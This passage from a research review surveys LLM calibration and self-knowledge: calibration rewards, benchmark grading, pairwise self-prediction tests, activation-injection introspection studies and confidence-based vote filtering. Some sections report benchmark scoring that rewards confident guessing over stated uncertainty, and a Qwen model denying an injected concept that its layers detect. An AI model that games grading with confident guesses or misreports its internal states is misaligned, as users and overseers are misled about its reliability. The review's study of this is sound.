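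RLCR's advantage over the second network was greater on tasks outside the training set. On those tasks, its average ECE was still 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.46 and 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward. RLCR-trained models' confidence in competing answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%. For example, a model might report 80% confidence in 42 on one attempt and 70% confidence in 36 on another.

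### Metacognitive feedback

RLCR rewards confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewards confidence that matches how consistently the model gives the same answer, which the paper calls faithful calibration. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful. The reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy and factual calibration, so it uses correct answers, unlike some other training rewards.

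The model attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes, and the researchers estimate its actual consistency on that sentence by sampling. The share of sentences where the two roughly agree is its faithfulness score, F. The model must also predict F, and the accuracy of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that score above the average for the same question. Metacognitive feedback multiplies the faithfulness part of that advantage by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences agree, F is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 then gives Z = 0.96 and a multiplier of 1.96, while a prediction of 0.25 gives a multiplier of 1.75. Even a bad prediction keeps most of the boost, so some of the benefit may come simply from giving extra weight to good attempts.

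Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to elicit faithful uncertainty. The largest gain over standard reinforcement learning was 63%, for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.51 without the multiplier. Llama scored 0.77 without it, so its gain was 9%.

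After training, accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. But faithfulness and truth did not always improve together. The study's Brier score compares a model's consistency with whether its answers are right, and lower is better. For Llama, standard reinforcement learning lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.20, while metacognitive feedback lowered it only to 0.26.

### Grades that reward guessing

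Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want the creators of the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, and argue that adding separate tests for hallucination won't be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument formally, and lists GPQA, MATH and the programming benchmark SWE-bench among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

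Charging for errors would change the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

A penalty of one point makes it worth answering above 50%, and a penalty of three points above 75%.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. A right-or-wrong grade doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model could guess and honestly add that it is only 30% sure. Damani and colleagues' results also suggest that such rewards are only part of the cause. Training on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward raised the average calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.40 to 0.46, so most of the error predated that training.

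Better grading also can't supply information that a model lacks. If a model is equally confident on 100 questions and right on 80, its best policy is to answer all 100, even with a three-point penalty for each error. It earns 80 − 60 = 20 points but makes 20 confident mistakes.

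## Whether a model knows more about itself than about other models

Models tend to fail the same questions, so a model can predict its own failures well just by recognising what is hard for models in general. Ackerman's delegation game controlled for features such as a question's length and topic, but such controls miss any source of difficulty the researcher did not measure. A second model is a better control because it receives the same question and its predictions can depend on anything in it.

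If a model has private self-knowledge, it should predict its own results better than another model does. The comparison has to work in both directions, because if model A predicts A's results better than model B does, A may simply be the better judge of difficulty, and then it will also beat B at predicting B's results. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) strictly define the privileged access that such knowledge requires. The model can recover the information because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably do so. The reports of sampling temperature that Song, Lederman and colleagues examined don't meet this definition, since other models could make them equally well.

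### Yes/no forecasts from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) ran the comparison on 20 models, including Claude models from 3 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5, GPT models from 4o to 5.2 and Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 3.1 Pro. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's capacity to judge, question by question, what it can do, where the judgment is specific to that model and made without using the ability being judged.

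The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, with its source passages removed), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), legal tasks (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH and the harder Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). Each supplied between 421 and 1,000 questions. Before attempting a question, the model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer. In a second version, a model that had succeeded with extra information judged whether it would have succeeded without it.

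How often a model answered yes was only weakly related to how often it was right. It partly reflected a general tendency to answer yes, since models that did so more than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, with a median correlation of about 0.5.

Moran and Whiting used factor analysis to test whether the models were judging questions on a common scale. This method looks for a few hidden scales that could account for the correlations among many sets of answers. With yes/no answers, the ordinary correlation can understate how closely two models' scales agree. Suppose two models rank ten questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest eight and the other only to the easiest three. The ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33, but their five disagreements all run in the same direction, as they would if the models shared a scale and had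 different cut-offs. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the underlying scales agree after allowing for the cut-offs, and in this example it is 1.

On SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in the models' forecasts. MMLU-Pro and LegalBench also had a dominant factor, though three or four factors mattered. So on these factual and legal tasks, the models' forecasts largely agree on which questions are hard, and differ mainly in how hard a question must be before a model answers no. Mathematics and programming showed no single scale, but the answers violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

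A shared scale could be a sensible basis for forecasts, because the models' actual results also lie largely along one scale (68% of the variance on SQuAD). But the two scales match imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.591 across all SQuAD questions. The correlation fell to 0.230 on contentious questions, where between 10% and 90% of models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.431 to 0.075. Some of this drop occurs because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range, which lowers any correlation. For example, halving the spread of the questions would reduce a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.34.

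### Comparing two models at a time

The variance that the shared scale leaves unexplained could be noise or self-knowledge. Pairwise calibration distinguishes them by testing whether two models that differ in confidence also differ in performance. Counting yes and right as 1, and no and wrong as 0, each question gives two differences:

C = forecast(A) − forecast(B)

P = result(A) − result(B)

| Question | Forecasts | Results | C | P |
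|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | A yes, B no | A right, B wrong | 1 | 1 |
| History | A yes, B no | A wrong, B right | 1 | −1 |
| Easy sum | Both yes | Both right | 0 | 0 |

The chemistry question is concordant, because the more confident model did better. The history question is discordant. The easy sum makes both models look well calibrated but provides no evidence that either knows anything specific to itself.

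The score for a pair of models is the Kendall's τ-b rank correlation between C and P over all questions. It runs from −1 to 1 and adjusts for ties. Suppose A and B answer ten questions: six like the easy sum, two like the chemistry question, one like the chemistry question with the models' roles reversed, and one like the history question. Then τ-b is about 0.51.

Moran and Whiting found far smaller averages of 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. If two models were each right half the time and shared no difficulty scale, τ would be about 0.18 when each model's yes/no forecasts matched its own results 60% of the time. It would be about 0.04 when they matched 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

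Moran and Whiting then shuffled the data to pair model A's forecast and result on one question with model B's forecast and result on another. This left each model's calibration unchanged but removed anything the two models shared. On every benchmark except MATH, τ was clearly higher for the shuffled data than for the real data. Most of what the real forecasts capture therefore cancels out when one model's numbers are subtracted from the other's, as shared knowledge of question difficulty would.

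The small remainder was statistically significant, but differences in overall accuracy between models can produce it. In the extreme case, B always predicts failure and always fails. C and P then equal A's forecasts and results, so the pair scores high if A is well calibrated in the ordinary way. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the average τ vanished on every benchmark except MATH.

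### Solving a problem to see whether one can

On MATH, τ stayed level even among equally accurate models. The signal came from pairs of one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training, which had a median τ of 0.129, while pairs of the same type showed no significant signal. Moran and Whiting searched the traces for signs of a worked solution, such as equations, numbered steps and concluding phrases. In many of the cases behind the high scores, the reasoning model had solved the problem when asked whether it could solve it.

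Moran and Whiting want to know whether a model can assess an ability without exercising it, so their definition excludes finding out by trying. The distinction matters for routing, where a system chooses which model should receive a question, because forecasts save no computation if every candidate has to solve the problem first. Where the confidence came from matters much less when deciding whether to trust an answer, and Yoon and colleagues count confidence that comes from reasoning as a real ability.

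The result for pairs of reasoning models is harder to interpret. The difference in confidence between two reasoning models does not help predict which of them succeeds, though it should if trial solutions revealed a model's own mistakes. Moran and Whiting take this as a sign that the models are computing and not introspecting. But a model may judge its own wrong trial solution to be correct, or both models may solve so many of the problems that few are left for comparing them.

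### What a yes or no may hide

A single yes/no forecast could hide small differences in self-knowledge, because a model answers yes whether it is 95% or 60% sure. Moran and Whiting give three reasons for using it anyway. Some providers do not supply token probabilities, and even when they do, a reasoning trace largely settles the yes or no before the model writes it. Models from different companies use percentage scales differently, which would distort comparisons. And subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels much of the bias from the question's wording.

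They also ran a finer test on one mid-ranking model per benchmark, and on two for SQuAD. They sampled 20 forecasts per question from each model at temperature 1 and used the share of yeses as its confidence. The table compares the AUROC of this share with that of three other predictors of the same model's results: the average of all the models' single forecasts, a simple classifier that used surface features of the question, and a classifier that also used features of the forecast's reasoning trace, such as its length and how often it included words like "maybe" and "wait".

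| Benchmark and model | Own forecasts | All models' forecasts | Question features | Question and trace features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
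| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

Moran and Whiting report that the trace classifier beat the model's own forecasts on three of the six benchmarks (LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro). The traces evidently contain information that the model's yes-or-no forecasts leave out. The comparison was uneven, though, because only the classifier learned from graded answers. On those three benchmarks, the question's features alone did at least as well as the model's forecasts.

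The average forecast of all the models beat the model's own forecast in six of the seven rows. We would expect this if models lack private knowledge, but averaging also removes noise, so it would help even if each model had a little private knowledge. Repeating the forecasts therefore addresses only part of the objection, and Moran and Whiting did not repeat the pairwise analysis with graded confidence.

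Evidence from activations suggests that a model may hold information about its own correctness that other models lack. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. Each probe read the activations of either that model or another model processing the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether one model will succeed is usually right about the other too.

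Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On all three factual question sets, each model's own activations now predicted its results better than the other model's did. This advantage equalled about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. It first appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit each model retrieving facts it happens to have stored. On mathematics, they found no advantage at any depth.

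The advantage on factual questions is real but very small. The gains Ashuach and colleagues report after adding a 32-billion-parameter model imply that a model's own probe scored close to 0.5 on these questions, averaged over layers, and never much above 0.57. Selecting questions on which the models differ also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that Llama will succeed is then a sign that Qwen will fail. This inflates the gap, which can happen only if at least one of the models has a signal of its own.

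### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from testing whether models can predict what they will say, rather than whether they will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked, without any visible reasoning, to name the second character of the continuation it would write. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

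Untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common reply would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new types of prompt, Llama 3.1-70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

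A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not merely memorised facts about its earlier self.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out, inside the network, the word it would write and then extracting the character. That would explain why self-prediction failed for properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, since a model can't write a whole review in a single step. The advantage also disappeared when Llama predicted whether a hint or a challenge would change its answer, which matters more in practice. Llama was 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate when predicting the same thing about Llama.

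Self-simulation is a limited form of self-knowledge. It would not meet Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard for introspection, because an outsider could run Llama on the prompt with no more computation and read the second character. Simulation also doesn't reveal whether an answer is true. From it, a model could at most learn what it would answer and how consistently, which is also what trained forecasts tended to follow on unfamiliar questions. Binder and colleagues cite one earlier test of knowledge about correctness, in which Kadavath and colleagues had models predict their own and each other's successes. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

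Van Duijn and colleagues describe another study by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. A model might be expected to have an advantage in judging its own language, since its judgement could draw directly on the probability it gives to a sentence.

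### Reporting on activations

Other experiments test directly whether models can report their own activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity. The researchers chose a direction in the network's activations, measured how strongly each sentence in a set activated it, and labelled the sentences high or low. The model saw some labelled sentences in its prompt and had to label a new one.

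Models did this better than chance. They did better with more examples, with directions that had a recognisable meaning, and with directions that accounted for more of the variation in their activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

The labels come from activations, but a reader may be able to work them out from the sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this on sentences about morally acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. When the direction was unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This alone is not decisive, because Li and colleagues had already found that models report meaningless directions poorly. Stronger evidence came from directions that accounted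 for much of the variation in activations. For these, a simple classifier that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, did as well as the model or better, so the task does not require privileged access.

Inserting a concept into a model's activations avoids this problem, because nothing in the text reveals it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added a concept's activation pattern to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026), Claude Opus detected the injection about one time in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

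A model might notice that something is odd without recognizing that the oddity is in its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected some injections, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both models often reported an injection on the new trials too, and they could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude.

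They also argue that introspection requires the model to represent something about its own states, so privileged access alone is not enough. A one-line rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large would pass many injection tests without any such representation.

*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) provides evidence that a model can partly identify a concept injected into it, beyond sensing that something is odd. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied in its responses that anyone had injected a concept, but its internal layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work in AI systems raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. When the model guessed which of nine concepts was present, its guesses carried 1.05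 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, whereas generic noise would carry none.

Simple detection rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the prompt, and a model may deny an injection out of a trained habit of denying that it has mental states. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the main experiments on a wide range of models and examined such denials. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, though the strongest candidates for real introspection are company models that outsiders can't examine in the same way. Even a model that clearly detects injections might not know when its answers are wrong, since a wrong answer need not produce an unusual internal state.

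### Identity and overall ability

A model could lack private knowledge about individual questions and still know roughly how capable it is, which would be enough to set a sensible cut-off on a shared scale of difficulty. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes a quick experiment that asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They recognised their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. This is a small failing, since a model's product name has no necessary connection with what it can do.

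The errors about ability matter more. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a single measure of a model's overall ability. Recent models generally underestimated themselves. Variengien then gave models web access and let them test their abilities by writing and running code. The models barely changed their estimates, and most of the change came from working out how recent their training data was and inferring that they must be a newer model.

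Models can underestimate their general level and still be overconfident on individual tasks, because the two judgements can have different sources. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come largely from training text about earlier, weaker models, and much less from their own performance. A model's forecast about a particular program or proof may instead depend on how plausible a solution looks.

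## Using confidence to weight, filter and stop reasoning traces

A program can use a confidence signal to decide which traces count towards the answer and when the model has reasoned enough, even if the model has no private knowledge of itself. The best-known such method is DeepConf (Fu et al., August 2025). One version works on finished traces, and another stops traces before the model finishes them.

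### Voting with finished traces

The offline version of DeepConf starts with a set of complete traces for one problem:

1. Score each trace by its token confidence, averaged over its least confident stretches or over its last 2,048 tokens.
2. Keep only the top 10% or the top 90% of traces.
3. For each answer, add up the scores of the kept traces that reach it.
4. Return the answer with the highest total.

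If C(t) is the score of trace t, the total for answer a is

V(a) = Σ C(t), over the kept traces that end in a

Setting every score to 1 and keeping all the traces gives plain majority voting.

Suppose five traces end as follows.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12, 11, 10 | 3 | 33 |
| 42 | 18, 17 | 2 | 35 |

Plain voting returns 36 and weighted voting returns 42. Keeping only the top 40% of traces would also return 42, because both remaining traces give that answer. Weighting can overturn a vote only if the ratio of the losing answer's average score to the winning answer's is greater than the ratio of the winner's votes to the loser's. Here the average score is 17.5 for 42 and 11 for 36, a ratio of 1.59, and the vote ratio is 1.5.

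Real averages are evidently rarely that far apart. Across 23 combinations of models and benchmarks, Fu and colleagues report average accuracy of 83.0% for plain voting and 83.2% for voting weighted by confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by the same score raised accuracy to 84.5%, so most of the gain came from filtering.

The researchers generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces for each problem. Each run drew 512 traces from the pool and applied the voting methods to them, and the figures are averages over 64 runs. The table shows results for filtering by the last 2,048 tokens. HMMT, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

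| Model and problems | Plain voting | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |

The 99.9% in the top row is DeepConf's headline result. Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is 3.3 percentage points, and the rise from 97.0% is less than one problem. The 64 runs make the averages precise for these problems, but we can't tell from them how the method would do on others. DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT is larger, at just over four problems.

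The results also depend on how the score is calculated. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, scoring each trace by its last 10% instead of its last 2,048 tokens raised filtered accuracy from 80.2% to 86.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, scoring by the average over the whole trace lowered filtered accuracy from 88.9% to 80.3%.

### How a filter can favour a confident error

Suppose 350 of 512 traces give the right answer, 100 give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Keeping the top 10% leaves 51 traces. If 40 of them give that wrong answer and 11 give the right one, filtering changes the majority vote from right to wrong. Keeping the top 90% removes only 51 traces, so it can't reduce the right answer's lead of 250 votes below 199. This more cautious setting therefore rarely changes the result, for better or worse.

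Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. In a separate comparison, they tested 20 combinations of models and competitions and scored each trace by its least confident window. They took each method's best accuracy over different numbers of traces. Keeping only the top 10% of traces raised accuracy in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in eight, by up to 4.7 points.

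The best cut-off varied too. Qwen3-8B did best on AIME 2025 with 90% of its traces kept, while Qwen3-32B did best on HMMT with 25% kept. An operator without an answer key can't tell which cut-off will work best on a new set of problems.

### Cutting traces short

The offline version saves no computation, because the model must finish every trace before the program can rank them. The online version uses the least confident window as its score, since a program can track that while the model writes:

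1. Generate 16 complete warm-up traces for the problem.
2. Set a threshold at the score that separates the top 10% of them from the rest (the aggressive setting) or the top 90% (the cautious one).
3. Generate further traces, and abandon any trace whose average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold.
4. After each new trace, compute the leading answer's share of the weighted vote. Stop when this share reaches 95% or the number of traces reaches a limit, such as 512.

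Halving or doubling the 16-trace warm-up changed accuracy by less than one point in tests on three models and five benchmarks, even though the top 10% used to set the threshold is only one or two traces. However, Mallappa found that the weakest-window score tends to fall as a trace gets longer, so part of the rule's effect may be to discard long traces.

On AIME 2025, DeepConf's aggressive setting with online stopping cut GPT-OSS-120B's total token use by 84.7%, from 323 million to 49 million. Accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for plain voting in the same test. DeepConf's other headline figure, 99.9% accuracy, comes from a different setting, in which the model completed all 512 traces for every problem. Even with online stopping, the model used nearly 80 times as many tokens as it would with one attempt per problem, and a single attempt was right 91.8% of the time.

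Qwen3-8B used 53% fewer tokens on AIME 2025, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.1%. On HMMT, DeepSeek-8B used 64% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.6%.

Much of the saving comes from stopping at consensus. Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 with and without that rule:

| Method, up to 512 traces | Million tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 200 |
| Cautious setting, no consensus rule | 194 |
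| Cautious setting with consensus rule | 88 |
| Aggressive setting, no consensus rule | 140 |
| Aggressive setting with consensus rule | 66 |

In the cautious setting, abandoning low-confidence traces saved only 3%, and the consensus rule saved most of the rest.

A consensus rule can count plain votes, so it doesn't need token probabilities. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, using GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad-level science questions. It achieved 99% of the gain from plain voting with 29% of the tokens. But the rule never reached that level of accuracy on two of the 12 model-benchmark combinations in their main comparison. Like any rule based on agreement, it also stops early when the model repeats an error.

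### Newer models and harder problems

Iwase and colleagues also provide the broadest later test of DeepConf's scores. They generated 128 traces per problem from each of five open-weight reasoning models (64 for one model) and compared methods that used the same number of tokens. The table shows accuracy at five million tokens per problem on the science questions and on HMMT February 2026, a competition held after DeepConf appeared. "Filtered" means the top 10% of traces by tail confidence.

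| Model | Science, plain | Science, filtered | HMMT 2026, plain | HMMT 2026, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.9% | 49.5% | 76.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.7% | 47.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 49.0% | 38.1% | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 20.3% | 17.9% | 48.2% | 56.1% |
| Ministral3-14B | 14.2% | 9.7% | 45.8% | 34.5% |

Filtering lowered accuracy in nine of the ten cases. The test was harsher than the original in one respect. The top 10% of 128 traces is about 13 different traces, compared with 51 in Fu and colleagues' runs, and a few confident errors can dominate such a small group.

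But tail confidence itself was also a weak signal. Iwase and colleagues found that its AUROC among attempts at the same science question was between 0.494 and 0.583 for four of the models. For Ministral3-14B it was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so that model's wrong traces tended to be more confident than its right ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2026, the AUROC was higher, at 0.728, and weighting by tail confidence without filtering raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.3%.

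Filtering by confidence can also help less after further training. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered 160 votes by average log-probability, using a cut-off chosen on problems outside the test set. Filtering added 0.51 points for a base model and 0.01 for the same model after full reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the trained model's answers differed too little for filtering to help.

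*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to AIMO 3, a contest that allows five hours on one graphics processor for 50 olympiad-level problems. GPT-OSS-120B made eight attempts at each problem, and the program stopped if four gave the same answer. It weighted each attempt's vote by 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1), so an attempt with an entropy of 0.2 had a weight of 4.3 and one with an entropy of 0.5 had a weight of 2.7.

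The entry solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, while the organisers estimated that 20 attempts per problem would produce at least one right answer on about 45.5. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote, but some of it must come from the entry making only eight attempts per problem. In a small test with a Qwen3.5 model, the score was eight out of ten both with and without the entropy weights.

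DeepConf's gains were also small on tasks where a model operates websites. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that DeepConf's best version scored 43.8% on one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. On another, DeepConf scored at most 24.7%, compared with 27.4% when a model chose among the proposed actions.

### Attempts to improve the vote

If the right cut-off varies, a program might estimate it from the scores. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit two overlapping bell curves to each problem's confidence scores and keep the traces that belong to the higher-confidence curve. They then find the answer with the most support among the rejected traces. If that answer differs from the leading answer among the kept traces, they also remove the kept traces that give the rejected traces' answer.

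With 128 traces per problem, the full method raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 69.1% to 82.6%, compared with 73.8% for a fixed filter that kept the top half of traces. In Fu and colleagues' test, a fixed filter that kept the top 10% reached 83.9%, though with 512 traces. The full method's advantage over fixed filtering may therefore come largely from comparing it with a 50% filter. For Qwen3-32B, the method averaged 76.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for the top-half filter and 73.9% for plain voting.

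Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, change the weights instead. They found that confidence tends to rise more from the start of a trace to the end when the answer is right, and they add that rise to the average:

score = average confidence + β × (confidence in last 10% − confidence in first 10%)

An answer's total is its average score multiplied by the number of its traces raised to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an answer with 100 traces gets only twice the weight of one with 25 traces and the same average score, so confidence has more influence on the result. The method's reported accuracy on competition problems is higher than that of earlier confidence-weighted methods. But the best β differs between models, and choosing it requires some questions with known answers. Fu and colleagues had found that confidence in the first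 10% of a trace is only weakly related to correctness, so the rise in confidence is probably useful mainly because it reflects confidence at the end.

Iwase and colleagues propose a signal called prefix consistency. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, have the model rewrite the ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer, so the method doesn't use probabilities. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its right answers 66.0% of the time and its wrong ones 22.3% of the time. Prefix consistency had a same-problem AUROC of 0.719 on these questions, compared with 0.565 for tail confidence.

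They also prove when it can rescue a minority answer. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer, which return with probabilities r and w. With enough traces, the weighted vote is correct if the share of traces that give the right answer exceeds

w / (r + w)

With the rates above, the threshold is 0.223/0.883, or about 25%, instead of the 50% that plain voting needs. But these rates are averages, and right answers return less often on harder problems, where voting needs improvement. The gains in accuracy were modest. With one million tokens per science question, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 49.5% to 50.8% and Ministral3-14B from 14.1% to 17.4%. The savings in tokens were larger. In the median case, the method nearly matched the best accuracy of plain voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. It can't be used with commercial models that hide their traces, because the program has to restart the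 model partway through a trace.

### Stopping within a single trace

Reasoning models often keep generating tokens after their answer has stopped changing. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, sampled 128 answers at successive points in a trace and found that accuracy sometimes stopped improving within the first 10–20% of the available tokens. Their stopping rule, EAT, is designed to detect that point without sampling any answers.

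After each paragraph of reasoning, the program adds the marker that ends the thinking phase and computes the entropy E of the next-token distribution. If the entropy is still changing, the program removes the marker and the model carries on. Each check takes about as much computation as writing one extra token. The program keeps a running mean M and a running variance V of the entropy, and updates them with

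M ← 0.8M + 0.2E

V ← 0.8V + 0.2(E − M)²

It ends the reasoning when V, corrected for the first few values, falls below a chosen threshold. While the entropy stays constant and equals the running mean, V shrinks by a fifth with each paragraph.

The rule therefore stops reasoning once entropy is steady, even if it is still high. It stops a model that remains undecided between two answers if more reasoning isn't changing that. Steady uncertainty about how to word the answer doesn't prevent stopping either. The rule doesn't detect whether the settled answer is right, but stopping lowers accuracy only if the model would later have corrected itself.

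On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12–22% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The entropy can also come from a second, smaller model that reads the trace. Wang, McInerney and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 4-billion-parameter model to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose probabilities they could not see.

Other rules stop when entropy is low. HALT-CoT, described in *Think Just Enough* (2025), uses answer entropy but needs a separate threshold for each dataset. The paper's own method uses the entropy of the tokens in the first reasoning step to decide whether to continue. Such rules can stop before the answer has settled if entropy dips briefly. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by averaging the signal over several intermediate answers and testing statistically for a lasting change,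 which limits how often the program stops too soon.

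## Whether models act on their own doubts

In DeepConf and similar methods, a program uses the confidence signal to determine what happens next. The model itself could also respond to low confidence by working longer, trying again or asking for help. Models do sometimes decline a question or call a tool in such cases, but much less selectively than their confidence signals would allow.

### Doubt and the length of reasoning

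In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues tested nine models on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model rated its "feeling of knowing" from 0 to 1, under a prompt that forbade calculation. After solving it, the model gave a second score, the "judgement of learning". Both terms come from research on human memory, though here the second means confidence in a finished answer.

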